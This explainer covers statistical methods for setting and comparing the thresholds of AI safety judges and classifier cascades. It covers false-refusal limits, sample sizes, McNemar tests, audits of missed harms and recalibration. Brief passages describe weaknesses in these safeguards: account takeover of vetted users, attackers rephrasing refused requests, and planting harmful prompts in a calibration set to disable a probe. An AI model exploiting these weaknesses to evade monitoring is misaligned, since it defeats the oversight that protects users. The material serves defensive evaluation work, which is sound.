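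An attacker can also steal a vetted user's status by taking over their account. OpenAI lists this among the risks from trusted users and requires individual members to use stronger account security. Vetted users are still monitored, and some categories of help remain off limits to them. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity tasks.

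### Sorting the systems by purpose

| System | How it uses its thresholds | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | A low threshold escalates, and a higher one on the final score refuses | Saving computation |
| Gemini cascade | Two thresholds on one probe leave a band for a language model | Saving computation and marking doubt |
| Qwen3Guard, in training | Conflicts between a strict and a loose model get their own label | Marking doubt |
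| Qwen3Guard, in use | The developer counts controversial text as safe or unsafe | Serving different policies |
| OpenAI's two-tier monitor | A broad topic filter selects what a reasoning model reads | Saving computation |
| OpenAI's account settings | Risky users get a stricter boundary, vetted ones a looser one | Serving different policies |

None of this work tests mixed thresholds against equal ones. Anthropic changed the models and the arrangement of the judges from one version to the next. Kramár and colleagues varied the probe's thresholds but kept the language model used with it at one level of caution. The Qwen Team compared two modes of a single judge, and OpenAI's published results compare whole models or whole sets of safeguards.

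Equal thresholds would make little sense in the cascades anyway. If the first judge in the example service flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, as Anthropic's second judge did on WildChat, it would send only 46% of the harmful ones to the second judge.

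## How can a developer test whether a mixed panel is better?

The published safeguards leave this open, but a developer can settle it for its own service by running the same judges on the same requests and combining their scores in different ways. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Gather harmful and harmless requests and label them under the policy that the service will enforce.
2. Run every judge, including any arbiter, on every request and save the raw scores.
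3. Split the requests into two halves, keeping rewordings of the same request together.
4. Set a limit on false refusals and another on reviews. On the first half, find the thresholds that catch the most harmful requests within both limits. Do this separately for a mixed panel, an equal panel, pooled scores and the best single judge.
5. Apply those thresholds to the second half and compare the results.

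Labelling is the slowest step. For FlexBench, Ding and colleagues had an AI model propose each label, two people check it in turn, and a senior annotator settle any differences. Each annotator got through about 90 items an hour this way, instead of 25. The shortcut is risky when the labels will be used to compare AI judges, because people may accept the model's suggestions too readily, which would favour judges that make the same mistakes as that model.

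A developer who saves the judges' scores can work out what any panel would have decided. The arbiter also has to score every request, because different panels would send it different requests. In an "equal" panel, each judge's threshold should be set so that it wrongly flags the same share of harmless requests, since a score of 0.7 can mean different things coming from different models.

The mixed panel can't do worse than the equal one on the first half, because the search for its thresholds includes equal ones. Only the second half can show whether the mixed panel has a real advantage or its thresholds just fit the quirks of the requests in the first half.

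Results can be noticeably worse on the part of the data that wasn't used to choose the threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (November 2026) tested Jev, a judge that gives the probability that a request is harmful. They chose a threshold that refused at most 10% of the harmless prompts in one part of their data. It refused 14% of the harmless prompts in the rest, but there were only 100 of these, so much of the increase could be chance.

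### Matching false refusals and reviews

A panel that refuses more requests will usually catch more harm, even if its thresholds are poorly chosen. The table compares three pairs of judges from the example service. Each pair refuses a request if either judge flags it, and the judges' errors are independent.

| Thresholds | False refusals a day | Missed harms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 68,000 | 33 |
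| 2.33 and 2.33 | 19,900 | 63 |
| 1.82 and 1.82 | 68,000 | 14 |

In the first two rows, the mixed pair nearly halves the missed harms but refuses more than three times as many harmless requests. At the same number of false refusals, the equal pair misses fewer than half as many harms as the mixed pair.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results show the same problem in real data. They compared a single threshold with two thresholds that leave an undecided band between them. For prompts in the band, Jev checks the model's answer before the user sees it.

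| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.50 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Two thresholds, 0.30 and 0.90 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| One threshold, 0.765 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Two thresholds, 0.60 and 0.80 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Each system in the first two rows makes fewer errors of one kind, so those rows can't show which is better. At the same refusal rate, the single threshold beats the original two-threshold system without checking any answers. With better thresholds, the two-threshold system does slightly better than the single threshold, but only on the data used to choose them. On the prompts held back from tuning, the two systems perform equally well.

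The limit on reviews matters for a similar reason. In the earlier example with an arbiter, the mixed pair sent about 10% of traffic for review and the equal pair sent about 5%. If the arbiter could handle only 5%, the developer couldn't use that mixed pair, however well it performed otherwise.

Developers should measure false refusals on ordinary traffic as well as on difficult prompts. The harmless prompts in this test come from XSTest and were written to sound dangerous, so refusing 4% of them doesn't mean refusing 4% of ordinary requests. Checking a realistic limit takes many more examples. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a developer would need about 100,000 harmless requests to see 50 refusals.

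Some judges can't match a chosen false-positive rate exactly because their scores move in large steps. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a GPT-4o classifier caught 56.4% of positive cases whether the permitted false-positive rate was 0.1% or 1%. When the limit rose to 5%, it caught 88.7%, but its actual false-positive rate was only 1.5%. To compare panels with such judges at the same false-positive rate, a developer can switch at random between two neighbouring thresholds.

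The error rates must come from counting decisions at the thresholds the system will use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes software that instead estimated error rates by interpolating between other thresholds. The software gave a false-positive rate of 50% for a classifier that had wrongly flagged 23 of 1,500 cases, or 1.5%.

### Why one benchmark isn't enough

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also varied Jev's single threshold and measured the effect on two sets of harmful prompts. AdvBench has 520 mostly blatant requests. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts written as counterparts to its 250 harmless ones.

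| Jev's threshold | AdvBench answered | Harmful XSTest answered | Harmless XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 67.1% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| 0.765 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 1.0% | 21.0% | 1.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 let through only three more AdvBench prompts, but 27 more from the smaller XSTest set. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so almost all of them scored above every threshold in the table. The average was 0.87 for harmful XSTest prompts and 0.14 for harmless ones.

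A developer who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the threshold hardly matters and choose 0.90 to avoid false refusals. They would probably also find no difference between a mixed panel and one with equal thresholds, because either would catch nearly every harmful request. A useful test set needs harmful requests that score near the thresholds. The developer should report results for each source separately, because an average over both sets depends on how many prompts come from each.

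"Answered" in this test means only that the model didn't refuse. One of the researchers read 40 answers the unprotected model gave to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might have given more dangerous answers.

### How many harmful examples are enough?

In the earlier example with an arbiter, the mixed pair caught 95.0% of harmful requests and the equal pair 96.5%. Telling two such systems apart takes a surprisingly large test. If each judges its own set of harmful examples, a standard formula gives the number that each needs:

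examples per system ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The 7.85 comes from two common standards, a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detection rates of 95.0% and 96.5% require about 2,840 examples per system.

Testing both systems on the same examples usually takes fewer, because an unusually hard set then affects both. The number depends on how often their decisions differ. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, give a formula for comparing two medical tests on the same patients. Applied to the same detection rates, it gives these numbers:

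| Harmful examples on which the systems differ | Shared examples needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 |
| 4% | 1,350 |
| 5% | 1,700 |
| 8.2% (misses unrelated) | 2,800 |

The two pairs in the arbiter example would differ on about 5% of harmful requests if they used the same judges and arbiter, so the developer would need about 1,700 examples.

McNemar's test is the usual way to analyse the results. It uses only the discordant cases, here the harmful requests that one system catches and the other misses. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026) explains that requests both systems catch or both miss don't show which is better. If the two systems are equally good, each discordant case is equally likely to favour either one.

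With 1,700 examples and 85 discordant cases, the expected result is that the equal pair catches about 55 of the 85 and the mixed pair 30. The test statistic is

(55 − 30)² ÷ (55 + 30) = 7.35

which is above 3.84, the cut-off for the 5% level. A split of 48 to 37 would give only 1.42, which could easily be chance.

The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly and needs at least six discordant cases, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) shows that, with this requirement, a change that truly improved 5% of 60 tasks would reach significance only about 8% of the time.

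In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's comparison at a 4% refusal rate, the two-threshold system let through only five fewer harmful prompts than the single threshold, so the difference could not be significant under the exact McNemar test. Less strict versions of the test could give a significant result with five cases if all five favoured the same system. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that these versions detect real differences more often than the exact test does. The developer should choose a version before seeing the results.

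A few mistakes make a test look stronger than it is. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that applying a common correction for shared examples to the output of three standard calculators halves the result, giving 515 instead of 1,028 in one example. Related examples can also mislead, because a hundred rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than a hundred different attacks. Trying 20 mixed panels and reporting only the best one makes a lucky result much more likely.

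The number of harmful requests a developer needs to label depends on how often the two panels differ, which nobody knows in advance. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from pancreatic cancer, where the required number of patients ranged from 186 to 598 depending on how often two tests agreed. A developer could label a few hundred requests first, count how often the panels differ without looking at which did better, and then decide how many to label in total.

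### The misses nobody sees

Usually nobody checks the requests that every judge clears, so the developer doesn't learn which of them were harmful. If the developer counts only the harmful requests that at least one judge flagged, a system that refuses whenever any judge flags a request will always appear to catch 100% of harmful requests.

Breast screening programmes learn of many misses through interval cancers, but an AI service has no comparable signal, because someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to report the AI's answer. User reports are incomplete even on social media, where the people who see harmful posts are often not the ones who wrote them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that reports on Pinterest were only weakly related to how much violating content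 users saw.

The developer therefore has to audit a random sample of cleared requests. *Doing Audits Right* (2025), which covers audits of online platforms, notes that a sample taken after moderation shows what users still see but not what the filters removed. Cleared requests can likewise show how many harms the judges miss, but to calculate a detection rate, the developer also needs to know how many they catch.

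Even if an audit of *n* random requests finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 30,000 audited requests, the limit is about 1 in 10,000.

The example service clears nearly a million requests a day. If 1 in 10,000 of those were harmful, it would miss almost 100 harmful requests a day, or about a tenth of all it receives. Two independent judges under the "either" rule miss 63 a day, and an audit of 30,000 cleared requests would have about a one in seven chance of finding none of them. At 40 seconds per request, that audit would take 333 hours.

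Drug safety researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 audited requests concern biology and no harm is found among them, the rate of harm for biology requests could still be as high as 1 in 100.

### Finding more misses with fewer audits

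A developer can make audits more efficient by sampling suspicious requests more heavily. With a single judge at a threshold of 2.33, about 15% of the example service's cleared requests score above 1, and these include about 91% of the missed harms. Auditing 30,000 cleared requests at random would find about eight harms, while auditing 30,000 drawn from that 15% would find about 46.

The sample must still include some low-scoring requests, or it will miss harmful requests that the judges wrongly scored as low-risk. Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection and then correct for the unequal chances. If the auditors were ten times as likely to choose one request as another, the first counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. At Pinterest, this method raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. But in a simulation, relying too heavily on the risk scores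 made the estimate much less precise.

Pinterest uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a labeller that wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless items is wrong about half the violations it reports. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the labeller's detection rate and *f* is its rate of wrong flags.

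Harm is even rarer among requests that safety judges have already cleared. In an audit of 30,000 requests that the two judges cleared, the same labeller would flag about 30 harmless requests and at most two harmful ones, so people would have to check every flagged request. The labeller may also share the judges' blind spots, in which case the audit could miss the requests it is meant to find.

Random audits are also a poor way to compare panels. Distinguishing a rate of 50 missed harms per million cleared requests from a rate of 35 would take about three million audits per panel. A developer can much more easily run both panels on the same live traffic, with only one controlling the answers, and label only the requests on which their final decisions differ.

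The mixed and equal pairs, each with an arbiter, would decide differently on about 50 harmful and 1,600 harmless requests a day. The service could collect the 85 harmful discordant cases in under two days, and people would need to label about 2,850 requests. The result would show which panel catches more harmful requests and which makes fewer false refusals, but not how many harmful requests both miss.

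### Keeping the thresholds up to date

A comparison is reliable only while the judges and traffic stay roughly the same. In the worst case Shire and Kim found, a model update caused many wrong flags, but an update can also make a judge too permissive. When they replaced version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2, a probe with a fixed threshold caught 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. The area under its ROC curve barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Users would be unlikely to complain, because the probe also wrongly flagged fewer prompts.

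Shire and Kim restored the intended rate of wrong flags without new labels. After the update, they rescored a saved set of harmless prompts and moved the threshold until the probe flagged the target share of them. In nine tests, this brought the average rate to within about 4% of its target.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering, though. Shire and Kim replaced ten prompts in a set of 1,000 with harmful prompts that scored high on the probe. The threshold was supposed to make the probe flag 1% of the set, and the ten planted prompts accounted for all of that 1%. The new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Testing the probe on a second stored set, made up of harmful prompts, would reveal such a drop in detection.

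Updating one judge in a mixed panel can widen or close the gap between the thresholds. The developer should reset the updated judge's threshold and repeat the comparison, because the judge may now give different scores and make different mistakes. Pinterest runs the old and new versions side by side when it updates the model that guides its sampling, and people check a random subset of the labels every day.

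The prompts a service receives also change over time. If a chemistry course starts using the service, a test on prompts stored before it joined will underestimate how many students the judges refuse. Random audits can supply fresh harmless prompts and show whether harmful requests have become more common, which would lower the best threshold under the earlier cost formula.

Testing each harmful request only once makes a panel look safer than it is, because attackers rephrase and try again. A better test includes several versions of each request and counts the request as caught only if the panel refuses every version. Judges can be sensitive to changes that don't affect meaning. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated answers to questions about regulated subjects such as finance into five languages.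 Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across the languages only 80% of the time.

### Why agreement between judges says little

Raw agreement is easy to track because it needs no labels, but it is a poor way to detect problems when harm is rare. The example service's two independent judges agree on 98% of requests, almost entirely because both clear so many harmless ones, but they disagree on 37.5% of the harmful requests. If one judge broke and stopped flagging anything, their agreement would rise to 98.9%.

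Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same effect in a real judge. Command-A's verdicts on the safety of the translated answers matched 98.67% of the time, but scored only 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale like Cohen's kappa. Command-A called nearly every answer safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often if it had ignored the content.

Correcting for chance doesn't fully solve the problem, because a few disagreements about rare cases can reduce the corrected score to zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored −0.01 and −0.02 against human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement. A developer learns more by measuring agreement separately on labelled harmful and harmless requests, and counting how many harmful requests both judges miss.
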